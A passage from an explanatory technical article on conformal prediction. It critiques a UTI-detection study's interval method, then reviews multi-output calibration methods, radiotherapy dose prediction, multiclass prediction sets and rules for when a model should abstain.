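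Ugwu and colleagues also surveyed 42 nurses about graphs of the plain predictions, the simple intervals and the CCI intervals. The nurses used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with six statements, for example that a graph was clear, could be trusted and could influence a clinical decision. Their opinions of the plain predictions were mixed, and their opinions of the simple intervals were mostly negative. Most nurses agreed with all six statements about the CCI graphs. One wrote that a smaller range would make them more inclined to use the graph for diagnosis, and another wanted to see data on outcomes first.

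The survey is evidence that nurses find narrow intervals easier to use, but it does not test whether the intervals are correct. Nurses would presumably also have preferred narrow intervals from a method that was wrong. The researchers drew each interval graph in the paper's results table with the method's average width and a randomly chosen lower end, so the graphs do not show real cases.

### What the printed interval covers

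The predicted class is the only thing about the new day that affects the interval in step 4. Days with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same interval, although Ugwu and colleagues describe the width as adapting to the model's uncertainty. Each split therefore has only two possible intervals, one around 0.75 and its mirror image around 0.25.

The guarantee in the paper is that the interval contains the centre of the true class with probability at least 90%. If the prediction is right, the interval is built around that very centre and always contains it. If the prediction is wrong, the true centre is 0.5 away from the centre of the interval. Its nonconformity score is then

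S = 0.5²/σ(0.25) = 0.25/1.75 = 1/7,

so the interval contains it only if q is at least 1/7, or about 0.143. Coverage for a given cutoff can thus take only two values. It equals the classifier's accuracy if q is below 1/7, and it is 100% if q is at least 1/7.

The table shows the interval for a predicted UTI at four cutoffs. The last column leaves aside the undefined tail probability.

| Cutoff q | Interval | Width | Coverage | Days answered |
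|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0057 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.20 | the accuracy | all |
| 0.031 | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.47 | the accuracy | all |
| 0.08 | 0.36 to 1 | 0.64 | the accuracy | none |
| 0.143 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 | 100% | none |

Coverage can fall well below the promised level, as in this small example. Suppose a classifier gives every day a score of either 0.7 or 0.3, and 70% of its predictions are right in both groups, so its scores are perfectly calibrated. A right prediction has a nonconformity score of 0.05²/1.8 = 0.0014, and a wrong one has 0.45²/1.8 = 0.1125. Since 30% of the predictions are wrong, the 90% cutoff is 0.1125 when the calibration set is large. The interval for a predicted UTI runs from 0.3 to 1, so it misses the true centre, 0.25, whenever the prediction is wrong. Coverage is therefore 70% instead of 90%.

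The classifier in the study had an accuracy of 69%, and its coverage would be about the same unless q reached 1/7. That happens only if more than a tenth of the calibration days have a confidently wrong score, meaning 0.25 or less on a day with a UTI or 0.75 or more on a day without one. Every interval would then contain both centres and be useless for telling the classes apart.

### Why the reported widths do not fit

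The printed formulas also imply much wider intervals than the paper reports. A wrong prediction has a score on the wrong side of 0.5, so it is at least 0.25 from the true centre. Its nonconformity score is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25²/2 = 0.031. If more than 10% of the calibration predictions are wrong, fewer than 90% of the nonconformity scores are below 0.031, so the cutoff is at least 0.031.

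At that cutoff, the interval for a predicted UTI contains every p that satisfies (p − 0.75)² ≤ 0.03125 × (2.5 − p). It runs from 0.5 to 0.969, a width of about 0.47, and higher cutoffs give wider intervals. The reported average width is 0.20, and the averages in individual splits ranged from 0.10 to 0.33.

With 42 calibration days, an interval width below 0.47 would require the classifier to be right on at least 38 of them. At 69% accuracy, it should be wrong on about 13. If the days were independent, it would be wrong on four or fewer in only about one split in a thousand, yet all 20 splits had widths well below 0.47.

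The reported widths are also inconsistent with the abstentions. An interval narrower than 0.47 lies entirely on one side of 0.5, so the decision rule always gives an answer. With the reported widths, the system should never have abstained, but it abstained on 22% of days overall, and on one to six of the 12 test days in 19 of the 20 splits.

The code that produced these results may therefore differ from the paper's text. For example, if the code centred an interval of width 0.20 on the model's own score, the system would abstain whenever the score was between about 0.4 and 0.6, which could easily happen on a fifth of the days. This interval would still need its own justification, because the proof in the paper concerns a different interval.

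No public code or correction seems to settle the matter. The conference proceedings published the paper in March 2026 with the same formulas, and their record lists neither code nor a correction. Ugwu's *Curriculum Vitae* links to code for three other projects but not for this one, although it predates the paper's publication.

Readers can check the reported decisions without knowing how the code works. "I don't know" counts as a prediction set with both labels, which always contains the right one. The system answered on 78% of days, and 28% of those answers were wrong, so its sets missed the true label on about 0.78 × 0.28 = 22% of all days. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages from small test sets, but coverage of about 78% is well below the promised 90%.

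### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof starts with the rank argument, which is sound for S(f(X), Y′), the nonconformity score of the model's output for a new day, measured from the centre of the true class. The paper then asserts that this score is at most q exactly when the interval contains Y′. But the interval is built around the centre of the predicted class, and the model's score affects it only by determining that class. The paper uses the same symbol for the true and the predicted centre, so the substitution is easy to overlook.

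In the example with scores of 0.7 and 0.3, every wrong prediction has a nonconformity score of 0.1125. This equals the cutoff, so the condition S(f(X), Y′) ≤ q holds every day. Yet the interval misses the true centre on 30% of days, so the condition is not equivalent to the interval containing the true centre.

One of two smaller errors is in step 3, where the cutoff uses n instead of the standard n + 1. With no ties, the 38th smallest of 42 values gives coverage of 38/43, or 88.4%. The correct rank is ⌈43 × 0.9⌉ = 39, which gives 39/43, or 90.7%.

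The proof is meant to close this gap by comparing q with a second cutoff, s₍ₖ₎, that does have the required coverage. In the proof, q is no larger than s₍ₖ₎, which is taken to mean that a new nonconformity score is at least as likely to fall below q as below s₍ₖ₎. This is backwards, because a smaller cutoff cannot make a score more likely to fall below it. Correcting the rank would remove both errors but would not repair the interval.

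### Days from the same people

The random splits put days from the same person, and sometimes from the same flare-up, into the training, calibration and test sets. One man contributed 38 of the 117 days. Random splitting keeps the calibration and test days exchangeable within the experiment, but the results can only show how the system performs on further days from these eight people, not on new people.

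*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates the problem with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, while two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model tested on people it has never seen is right about half the time. If each person contributes ten records and only one record is held out at a time, the model can recognise the person by their speed and is always right. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports the same effect in real data, where results looked much better when records from one person could appear in both the training and the test set.

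One of the five inputs in the UTI study makes this more serious. It indicates whether there was a health event in the previous three days, and those events include UTIs, so on the second day of a flare-up it can already reflect the nurse's diagnosis from the first. It would help little on the first day, when an alert is most valuable. The researchers also tuned the classifier's settings on all 117 days, including those later used for testing, which may have made the accuracy look slightly better than it was.

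In a larger study, *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections*, Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2024) monitored 117 people with dementia for a total of 27,828 days. On participants who were not in the training data, their model detected 65% of UTIs and correctly cleared 71% of the cases without one. When they split the data by date instead, it detected only 55% of UTIs. They suspect that some people had different labels in the earlier and later periods, so patterns learned from a person's earlier days misled the model. Testing a model on people who are also in its training data can therefore make its results look either better or worse.

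Capstick and colleagues also let the model leave cases undecided, using fixed limits instead of conformal prediction. Scores up to 30% were green, scores above 80% were red and those in between were amber. Among new participants' green and red cases, the model detected 75% of UTIs and correctly cleared 88% of the others. But during two months of monitoring, an average of 69% of each participant's days were amber. This is close to the abstention rate of the simple intervals in the smaller study, and accuracy rose much more than it did with CCI. A low abstention rate is not an advantage if the answers are hardly more accurate than before.

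### A valid version of the method

CCI needs only a small change to become a valid conformal method. The rank argument shows that the model's score for a new day probably lies in the band around the centre of the true class. The system should therefore check both bands and keep every label whose band contains the score. In the notation of *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the prediction set is

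C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q},

where s(x, y) is the nonconformity score of label y for case x, here S(f(x), y′). With q as the 39th smallest of the 42 calibration values, the set contains the true label with probability at least 90%.

Suppose q is 0.08. The band for "UTI" runs from 0.36 to 1, and the band for "No UTI" runs from 0 to 0.64. These are the same two ranges that the printed method would report as intervals, but the system now compares them with the model's score:

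- A score of 0.8 lies only in the first band, so the answer is "UTI".
- A score of 0.2 lies only in the second, so the answer is "No UTI".
- A score of 0.45 lies in both, so the answer is "I don't know".

Abstention now depends on the individual day, as the researchers intended.

Ordinary absolute error would work better as the nonconformity score, because a confident, correct prediction would then always get the lowest score. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses this score for yes/no labels. Its system answers only if the prediction set contains exactly one label and otherwise passes the case to a person.

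A valid method would have to abstain more often than CCI did. The classifier was wrong on 31% of days, but at 90% coverage the sets can miss the true label on only about 10%. The remaining errors, on 21% of days, would need sets with both labels. If the classifier is wrong on half of the days when the method abstains, which is as bad as guessing, the method must abstain on about 42% of all days. At the 22% that the paper reports, nearly every abstention would have to fall on a day that the classifier would otherwise have got wrong.

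The guarantee would also apply to days with and without a UTI combined, so if infections were rare, the sets could miss most of them and still reach 90% coverage overall. Infection days make up nearly half of this dataset, but only because of how the researchers selected the days. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets with one class less common than the other. With a single cutoff, coverage of the less common class fell below 1% in the worst cases. Calculating a separate cutoff from each class's calibration cases guarantees coverage within both classes. In their tests, this raised coverage of the less common class by an average of 61.7 percentage points. For the UTI system, a calibration set with 20 infection days would be just large enough to make this useful, and the cutoff for "UTI" would be the 19th smallest of those days' 20 nonconformity scores.

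## Models with several outputs

Many models output several numbers for each case. A moderation model may score a message separately for insults, threats and other kinds of harm, and a panel can later rate the message on each scale. The simplest extension of conformal prediction treats each output as a separate model. Output j gets the interval f_j(x) ± q_j, where q_j is computed from that output's calibration errors. Two such intervals form a rectangle, and d of them form a d-dimensional box.

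Each interval has the usual guarantee for its own output, and accurate outputs get narrow intervals. This is enough if people use the outputs separately, for example when one team handles insults and another handles threats, but not if a decision relies on all the intervals being right.

### Ten intervals at 90%

Joint coverage is the probability that all the intervals contain their targets at once. If a model has ten outputs, each with 90% coverage, and the misses are independent, joint coverage is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At least one interval then misses its target for about two messages in three.

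Misses are rarely independent, and joint coverage has no useful lower limit unless we know how the misses are related. If all ten intervals miss on the same 10% of messages, joint coverage is 90%. If no two intervals miss on the same message, the ten shares of 10% add up to 100%, so every message has exactly one wrong interval and joint coverage is zero. The average number of wrong intervals per message is one in all these cases.

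*Copula-Based Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau, 2021) describes the dependence between outputs with a copula, a function that turns the individual probabilities of several events into the probability that they all happen. If each of d intervals has coverage u, the general bounds on copulas put joint coverage between max(du − d + 1, 0) and u. With 90% intervals, that range is 80% to 90% for two outputs and 0% to 90% for ten.

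### The Bonferroni correction

The standard remedy is to divide the error level α equally among the d outputs, so that each interval has an error level of α/d. With ten outputs and α = 0.1, each output gets a 99% interval. The chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual chances, 10 × 1% = 10%, however the misses are related. The shares need not be equal. With two outputs, a developer who cares more about threats than insults could allow a 2% miss rate for threats and 8% for insults.

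The correction needs many calibration cases. The rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/d)⌉ must not exceed n, which requires

n ≥ d/α − 1.

At α = 0.1, this means 99 cases for ten outputs and 9,999 for a thousand. With exactly 99 cases, each interval's width depends on the largest error for that output, so one badly rated message can widen it.

The intervals also become wider. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations to either side, and a 99% interval extends 2.58. A thousand outputs would need 99.99% intervals, which extend 3.89. Whether the correction is too conservative, as researchers often say, depends on how much the misses overlap. If the misses are independent, ten 99% intervals have a joint coverage of 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, barely above the required 90%. If all ten miss on the same messages, joint coverage is 99%, and 90% intervals would have been enough.

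### One nonconformity score for all outputs

Developers can avoid dividing the error level by giving each case one nonconformity score, the largest standardized error across its outputs:

S = max over j of |y_j − f_j(x)| / s_j,

where s_j is a typical error for output j. With q as the value at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among the calibration cases, the interval for output j is f_j(x) ± q·s_j. All the intervals contain their targets exactly when the new case's S is at most q, so the rank argument for a single output now gives joint coverage of at least 1 − α. At α = 0.1, nine calibration cases are enough for finite intervals, whatever the number of outputs. The method also adapts to related errors. If large errors tend to occur on the same messages, fewer messages have a large S, and q is smaller.

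An example with two outputs shows why the scales s_j matter. A model rates insults accurately and threats poorly, and data not used for calibration suggest typical errors of 0.04 for insults and 0.20 for threats. The developers have nine calibration messages and choose α = 0.2, so the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8.

| Message | Insult error | Threat error | Largest error | Largest standardized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
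| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | **2.00** |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | **0.36** | 1.80 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.20 |

Without scales, q is the eighth smallest of the largest errors, 0.36, and both intervals are ±0.36. The insult errors never exceed 0.08, so the noisy threat output makes the insult interval more than four times as wide as it needs to be. With scales, q is 2.00, so the insult interval is ±0.08 and the threat interval is ±0.40. The threat interval is slightly wider than before, but the area of the rectangle falls by three quarters. The Bonferroni correction uses the largest error for each output, which gives ±0.08 for insult and ±0.44 for threat.

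Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, show the same effect on an energy-efficiency dataset with two outcomes. Without scaling, both intervals were ±3.6. With their standardization, the first shrank to ±1.0 and the second grew to ±4.7.

### Ways to set the scales

Developers may not have other data for estimating the scales, and they cannot simply use the calibration cases. If they did, each calibration error would influence the scale that divides it, while the new case's error would have no influence on its scale. The standardized errors would no longer be exchangeable, and the guarantee would be lost. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this problem.

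Messoudi and colleagues use a copula to estimate from the calibration errors how often the outputs miss together. They then choose a common coverage level for the separate intervals that should give the desired joint coverage. For 90% joint coverage, the version that assumes independence gives each of ten intervals a coverage level of 0.9^(1/10), or 98.95%. The empirical version doesn't assume independence and in effect raises the common level until the box formed by the intervals contains 90% of the calibration cases. A box fitted this closely to the calibration cases tends to contain a smaller share of new ones. In simulations with ten outputs and a 90% target, Fan and Sesia measured joint coverage of 71% with 30 calibration cases and 89% with 500.

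*Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles* (Sampson and Chan, 2024) splits the calibration set in two. The first part gives each output a preliminary interval. For each case in the second part, the method measures how far each outcome lies outside its preliminary interval, relative to that interval's width, and keeps the largest value. The value at the usual rank then determines how much to widen or narrow all the intervals. This restores the guarantee. It also gives all the outputs the same coverage in large samples, which Sampson and Chan call balance. Without balance, a box could reach 90% joint coverage with infinite intervals for nine outputs and a meaningful interval only for the tenth.

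The two-stage method splits the calibration data, which leaves fewer cases for each step. On a dataset of stock portfolios with 15 calibration cases, it returned infinite intervals. An even split leaves seven or eight cases for the final step, and a finite 90% interval needs at least nine.

Fast transductive standardization, the method of Fan and Sesia, uses every calibration case for both purposes. It starts from an imaginary statistician who knows the new case's errors too. She could compute the mean and standard deviation of each output's errors over all n + 1 cases, and because every case would contribute equally, the standardized errors would remain exchangeable. Real developers do not know the new errors, so the method considers the possible values:

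1. It finds a box large enough for any value that the new errors could take.
2. It divides this box into cells according to how the new errors would rank among the calibration errors.
3. For each cell, it assumes that the new errors lie there and computes a tighter limit.
4. It reports a box that encloses what remains of all the cells.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of outputs, but a shortcut avoids listing them all. With absolute errors, the widths are the same for every new case, so the developers need to compute them only once.

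Means and standard deviations are sensitive to outliers. On river-flow data with eight outputs, the average box from this method had about eight times the volume of the two-stage box, probably because of a few extreme cases. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (Rousseau and Messoudi, 2026) therefore uses quantiles as scales. Its method forms a base rectangle from a quantile of each output's errors, such as the 90% quantile. The nonconformity score is the factor by which this rectangle must be scaled to just contain a case's errors. Adding one new case can move a quantile only between two neighbouring calibration errors, which makes it easier to allow for the unknown new errors. The resulting region is either a single box or a "staircase", a union of up to 2^d overlapping boxes that fits more tightly.

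Rousseau and Messoudi tested their method on 29 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs, and joint coverage was close to 90% on nearly all of them. The one exception they name at this level is a version with smaller base rectangles, which covered 79% on data about births. The model predicted one of the four outputs exactly in over 80% of cases, so one side of the base rectangle had length zero. They argue that the 90% quantile avoids this problem, but both recommended versions covered only 87% on a dataset labelled SF2. Sides of length zero may be the cause there too. If the model predicts two outputs exactly in 92% of cases each, and its errors on them fall on different cases, both sides have length zero and no scaling factor can make the rectangle cover the 16% of cases with an error.

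*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) chooses all the widths at once by optimization. For a box, the method finds the smallest one, measured by the sum of its half-widths, that contains all the calibration errors. It then removes the cases that determine the box's sides, fits the box again and repeats. Each round removes d cases, and the number of rounds is ⌊α(n + 1)/d⌋ − 1. With ten outputs (d = 10), 999 calibration cases (n = 999) and α = 0.1, nine rounds remove 90 cases.

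The Bonferroni correction would ignore the nine largest errors for each output, also 90 in total. But some of these may belong to the same case, so it may leave out fewer than 90 cases. Lützow and colleagues prove that their box always lies within the Bonferroni box. However, their formula implies the same minimum number of calibration cases as Bonferroni, d/α − 1, while the method using the largest standardized error needs only nine at α = 0.1.

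### How large the regions are

The table compares the methods. Where it gives two ratios, each is the method's average volume divided by that of fast transductive standardization in Fan and Sesia's simulation, first with 30 calibration cases and then with 500. The simulation had ten outputs, with noise standard deviations from 1 to 10.

| Method | Joint guarantee | Shape | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
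| Bonferroni correction | yes | box | never smaller than the multi-variable box |
| Largest error without scales | yes | box with equal sides | 121 and 178 |
| Empirical copula | only in the limit of large samples | box | 0.09 and 0.86, with coverage too low |
| Two-stage hyperrectangles | yes | box | 22 and 1.07 |
| Fast transductive standardization | yes | box | 1 and 1 |
| Scaling score, single box | yes | box | better average rank than the three other valid box methods tested on 29 datasets |
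| Scaling score, staircase | yes | union of boxes | best average rank of seven versions, smallest on 12 of the 29 datasets |
| Multi-variable conformal prediction | yes, for the main versions | chosen by the developers | ellipses 17% smaller than with split data |

Comparing boxes by volume makes their differences look larger when there are many outputs. In ten dimensions, a box with sides about 60% longer than another's has 121 times the volume, and one with sides 36% longer has 22 times the volume. With 500 calibration cases, the two-stage method and fast transductive standardization give nearly the same box, so the choice between them matters mainly for small samples. If all outputs are equally noisy, the errors don't need scaling, and using the largest unscaled error gave the smallest valid boxes in the same simulations.

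Changing a region's shape can reduce its size more than choosing better scales. Lützow and colleagues predicted a vehicle's position near an intersection three seconds ahead, with 2,000 calibration cases. Their ellipses had an average area of 5.64, compared with 6.82 for a method that used half the calibration cases to estimate the ellipse's shape. Because the errors formed three clusters, a union of three ellipses reduced the area to about 2.8, whether or not the data were split. *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction* (Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues, 2025) allows irregular regions for the position of a landmark on a medical scan, and reports better coverage and smaller regions than existing conformal methods.

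Elliptical regions are harder to use than boxes when each output has its own meaning. In an ellipse, the range for insults depends on the threat rating, so the moderators cannot read the intervals separately as they can with a box.

### Radiotherapy plans with a million outputs

*A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* (Brodeur, Charest and Archambault, 2026) applies these ideas to a model with about two million outputs. Before radiotherapy, specialists plan how much radiation each part of the body will receive. The model predicts this plan for patients with head-and-neck cancer. It gives a dose for every voxel, a small cube of the scan, on a 128 × 128 × 128 grid. The study used only the voxels inside the body.

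Pooling the errors from all voxels into one huge calibration set would invalidate the guarantee. Voxels from one patient resemble each other, so a new patient's voxels are not exchangeable with the pooled ones, and only the patients are exchangeable. The Bonferroni correction is impractical because a million voxels would require almost ten million calibration patients. The study had 100 patients left after training and randomly split them 25 times into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing.

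Brodeur and colleagues therefore gave each patient one nonconformity score and compared two ways to define it. The first is the patient's largest error over all voxels. At α = 0.1, it guarantees that every voxel's interval contains the planned dose for at least 90% of patients. The second is the 90th percentile of the patient's voxel errors, which guarantees that at least 90% of the voxels are covered for at least 90% of patients.

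They also tested two refinements. One calibrates separately for organs at risk, for the target regions around the tumour and for the rest of the body. The other divides each error by the disagreement among the 16 neural networks that make up the model. The table gives the share of test patients who met each criterion and the median interval width in gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. Doses ranged from 0 to 80 Gy.

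| Nonconformity score | Patients who met the criterion | Organs at risk | Targets | Rest of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 91% | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| Largest error, by region | 89–91% | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| 90% quantile | 90% | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 90% quantile, by region | 90–91% | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| 90% quantile, scaled | 90% | 15.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| 90% quantile, scaled and by region | 89–90% | 14.6 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

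All versions reached approximately the promised coverage, but the first is almost useless because its intervals are so wide. For organs at risk, they covered more than two thirds of the dose scale, although the model's average error was only 2.5 Gy. The worst voxel in each patient determines the width everywhere, so the intervals contained the planned dose in practically every voxel. Scaling this version widened the intervals for organs at risk to all 80 Gy. If the 16 networks predict nearly the same wrong dose in just one voxel, dividing the error by the tiny difference between their predictions produces an extreme nonconformity score.

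The same weakness appears when conformal methods outline tumours. A common approach expands the predicted outline until it is likely to contain the whole tumour. *Beyond morphological dilation* (Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga, 2026) shows that if the model misses a separate part of a tumour, the resulting sets still have formal coverage but become vacuous.

The quantile version gives narrower intervals because its guarantee is weaker. Even for a patient who meets the criterion, the intervals can miss the true value in up to a tenth of the voxels, and a small organ could lie entirely within that tenth. Calibrating by region reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the study treated all organs at risk as one region. Each of the three regional guarantees holds for 90% of patients, but all three hold together for only 70% if each fails for a different 10%.

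A box around the predicted doses can also contain plans that no doctor would accept. Suppose a tumour lies between the two parotid glands, which produce saliva, and the plan can spare either gland but not both. To include both plans, the intervals for each gland must extend from low to high doses. The box then also contains a plan with high doses to both glands. Brodeur and colleagues recommend that future work target clinically meaningful properties of the whole plan instead.

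Doctors might, for example, want an interval for the average dose to the spinal cord. A box with joint coverage gives a valid one, from the lowest to the highest average possible within the box, but with the widths above it would be far too wide. Separate voxel intervals without joint coverage do not guarantee a valid interval for the average. Calibrating on the average dose itself reduces the problem to a single output. *Metric-guided Image Reconstruction Bounds via Conformal Prediction* (2024) calibrated directly on measures used in planning radiotherapy after breast removal. Its bounds had valid coverage for those measures, while conventional pixel-wise bounds did not.

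### Classifiers with more than two classes

A classifier that sorts messages into several classes also has several outputs, one per class, which usually sum to 1. Each message belongs to exactly one class, so the targets are 1 for that class and 0 for the others. An interval around a class's output therefore has the same limitations as one around a yes/no score, and it is not a range for the probability of the class.

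Calibrating each category separately can give zero joint coverage, the worst case from the beginning of this section. Suppose a worthless classifier gives each of twelve equally common categories a score of 1/12 for every message. For any one category, the error is 1/12 on the 92% of messages that do not belong to it and 11/12 on the rest. With α = 0.1 and a large calibration set, q is 1/12, and every interval runs from 0 to 1/6. Each interval has 92% coverage because it contains 0. But no interval contains 1, so together they exclude every category, including the correct one.

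The largest error across the classes solves this problem and leads directly to a prediction set. If the true class has an output of f_k(x), its error is 1 − f_k(x). No other class can have a larger error, because the other outputs sum to exactly 1 − f_k(x). The nonconformity score is therefore 1 − f_k(x), and the set of plausible classes is

{k : f_k(x) ≥ 1 − q}.

Suppose q = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.55 for "harmless", 0.35 for "insult" and 0.10 for "threat". The set contains "harmless" and "insult", whose outputs are at least 0.3. The intervals, cut to the range from 0 to 1, are 0 to 1 for the first two classes and 0 to 0.8 for "threat". The intervals have the same guarantee as the set and contain the same information, but a reader could easily take the last one to mean that the chance of a threat is at most 80%. The set is easier to understand and usually better to report.

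Some moderation models instead let a message have several labels, such as both "insult" and "threat". Each label is a separate yes/no target, so the outputs need not sum to 1. The largest error across labels can still be used as the calibration score. This gives each label its own prediction set, and with probability at least 1 − α, every set contains the true answer for its label.

### Withholding one output or the whole answer

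If the outputs serve separate decisions, the model can withhold one and report the others. For example, if the threat interval is too wide, a moderation system could report the insult rating and send the message to a person for the threat rating. If the box is jointly valid, the probability that the system reports any wrong interval stays at or below α, however it chooses what to withhold, because leaving out an interval cannot make the remaining ones wrong.

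Separately calibrated intervals offer no such protection. Suppose a model has ten outputs with 90% coverage each, and the system reports only the narrowest interval for each message. If each output's interval misses only when it is the narrowest of the ten, every reported interval is wrong, even though each output has 90% coverage over all messages.

If a single decision depends on all the outputs, the system should withhold all of them rather than only some. A doctor cannot use a radiotherapy plan with the dose to one organ missing, and a bank that sets a credit limit may need a customer's predicted spending and credit score together. A classifier whose outputs sum to 1 should also withhold them all, because anyone can calculate a single missing output from the others. If its prediction set contains several classes that would lead to different actions, the system should abstain on the whole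 case.

This rule can leave many cases without a complete answer when there are many outputs. If each of ten outputs is too uncertain in 5% of cases, independently of the others, the system can give a complete answer in only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). Developers can raise this share by considering only the outputs that could change the decision. As with a single output, the error rate among the answered cases can still exceed α.

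Interval width can guide these choices only if it varies between cases. Most of the boxes in this section have the same size for every new case, so a width limit would accept every case or none. The system can still abstain based on where an interval lies, for example if the dose to an organ could exceed its safe limit. To identify patients whose plans are unusually hard to predict, the system needs widths that vary with the patient, as in the scaled versions of the radiotherapy study.

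## From interval to abstention

A model should abstain when a wrong answer would cost more on average than passing the case to someone else. C. K. Chow formulated this principle in 1957 in work on character recognition, and *Classification with Reject Option* traces most research on abstention back to it. Chow's rule is to abstain if

(chance that the answer is wrong) × (cost of an error) > (cost of a referral).

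Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to a wrong moderation decision and a loss of 1 to a human review. The model should abstain whenever its answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, that is, when the label probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. The error rate among accepted cases, called the accepted error, is then at most 10%, because no accepted case has a higher chance of error. If the loss from a review is more than half the loss from an error, the model should never abstain, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time.

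One kind of error is often worse than the other. Suppose the loss is 20 for passing a harmful message, 5 for removing a harmless one and 1 for a review. The model should then answer "no" when the probability that the message is harmful is below 0.05 and "yes" when it is above 0.8. Without the option of a review, it should switch from "no" to "yes" at 0.2. The range for abstention extends much further above this threshold than below it. The loss assigned to a review should also include the reviewer's mistakes.

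Nobody can observe the label probability, but developers can apply Chow's rule to a calibrated score without an interval. If the score is overconfident, the rule can assign an automatic "yes" when a review would have a lower expected loss. For example, if only 80% of the messages that score 0.95 are harmful, each automatic "yes" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the loss of a review, yet the rule would assign "yes" to all of them.

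### Three rules based on intervals

Developers who use intervals usually choose one of three rules:

- **Crossing rule:** abstain if the interval contains the decision threshold.
- **Width rule:** abstain if the interval is wider than a chosen limit.
- **Single-label rule:** abstain unless the prediction set holds exactly one label.

The crossing rule makes sense when the decision depends on a number. Suppose moderators remove every message with a mean severity rating of at least 0.5, and the interval for the rating is f(x) ± 0.31, as in the earlier example with 19 calibration messages. The system abstains if the score is between 0.19 and 0.81. In general, it abstains if

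|f(x) − t| ≤ q,

where t is the threshold. This is a fixed band around t. Conformal prediction supplies only the size of the band, and the order in which cases qualify for abstention is simply their distance from the threshold. A developer who told reviewers to check all scores between 0.19 and 0.81 would have the same system.

Calculating q adds a guarantee. An automatic decision can be wrong only if the rating falls outside its interval, so at α = 0.1 at most 10% of all messages get a wrong automatic decision. The error rate among only the messages that the system decides can be much higher.

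The width rule accepts either every case or none when all intervals have the same width. If widths vary, it can tell cases apart, but it ignores where each interval lies. For example, an interval from 0.55 to 0.95 is wide but shows whether the rating is above 0.5, while the narrower interval from 0.47 to 0.53 does not. The width rule is therefore more suitable when people use the number itself, such as a radiation dose, than when they only need to know which side of a threshold it is on.

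For yes/no labels, the single-label rule is more appropriate than the crossing rule. With q = 0.7, every interval f(x) ± q contains 0.5, so a system using the crossing rule would never answer. But the prediction set, as shown earlier, holds both labels only for scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With a single cutoff, the single-label rule also abstains within a fixed band, which extends |q − 0.5| on either side of 0.5. As the classifier improves and q falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the band shrinks to nothing. If q falls further, the band grows again because scores near 0.5 get empty sets.

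Separate cutoffs for the two labels make the band asymmetric. If q is 0.9 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no", the set contains both labels for scores between 0.1 and 0.6.

None of these rules accounts for the loss from an error or a referral. Chow's rule with a 10% limit concerns the chance of an error in each case, whereas α = 0.1 limits the average share of misses over all cases. A probability interval for a bin of scores is closer to what Chow's rule requires. If a bin's interval is 0.91 to 0.97 and is correct, an automatic "yes" is wrong for at most 9% of the messages in that bin.

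### Why 90% coverage does not mean 90% accuracy

Sets with both labels are never wrong, so the cases on which the model abstains can account for most of the coverage. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the accepted error by dividing the misses between empty sets, which are always wrong, and single-label sets. If the overall miss rate is exactly α, then

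α = (share of empty sets) + (share of single-label sets) × (accepted error),

and therefore

accepted error = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets).

Suppose α = 0.1 and 40% of the sets hold one label, while the other 60% hold both. Among 1,000 messages, the sets miss the true label 100 times, and all 100 misses fall on the 400 messages that the system answers, so the accepted error is 0.1/0.4 = 25%. The table shows other combinations at the same error level.

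| Single-label sets | Sets with both labels | Empty sets | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0% | 7% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 40% | 55% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 50% |

Choosing a smaller α may not help, because it also reduces the number of single-label sets. If α falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the share of single-label sets falls from 40% to 20%, the accepted error is still 25%.

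The formula is exact for smoothed conformal prediction in an online setting. "Smoothed" means that the method breaks ties at random, which makes the miss rate exactly α, and "online" means that it receives the true label of each case before predicting the next. With split conformal prediction, the miss rate depends on the calibration sample, so Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the method at a stricter level. With 1,000 independent calibration cases, running it at 6.6% keeps the true miss rate at or below 10% with a probability of at least 90%.

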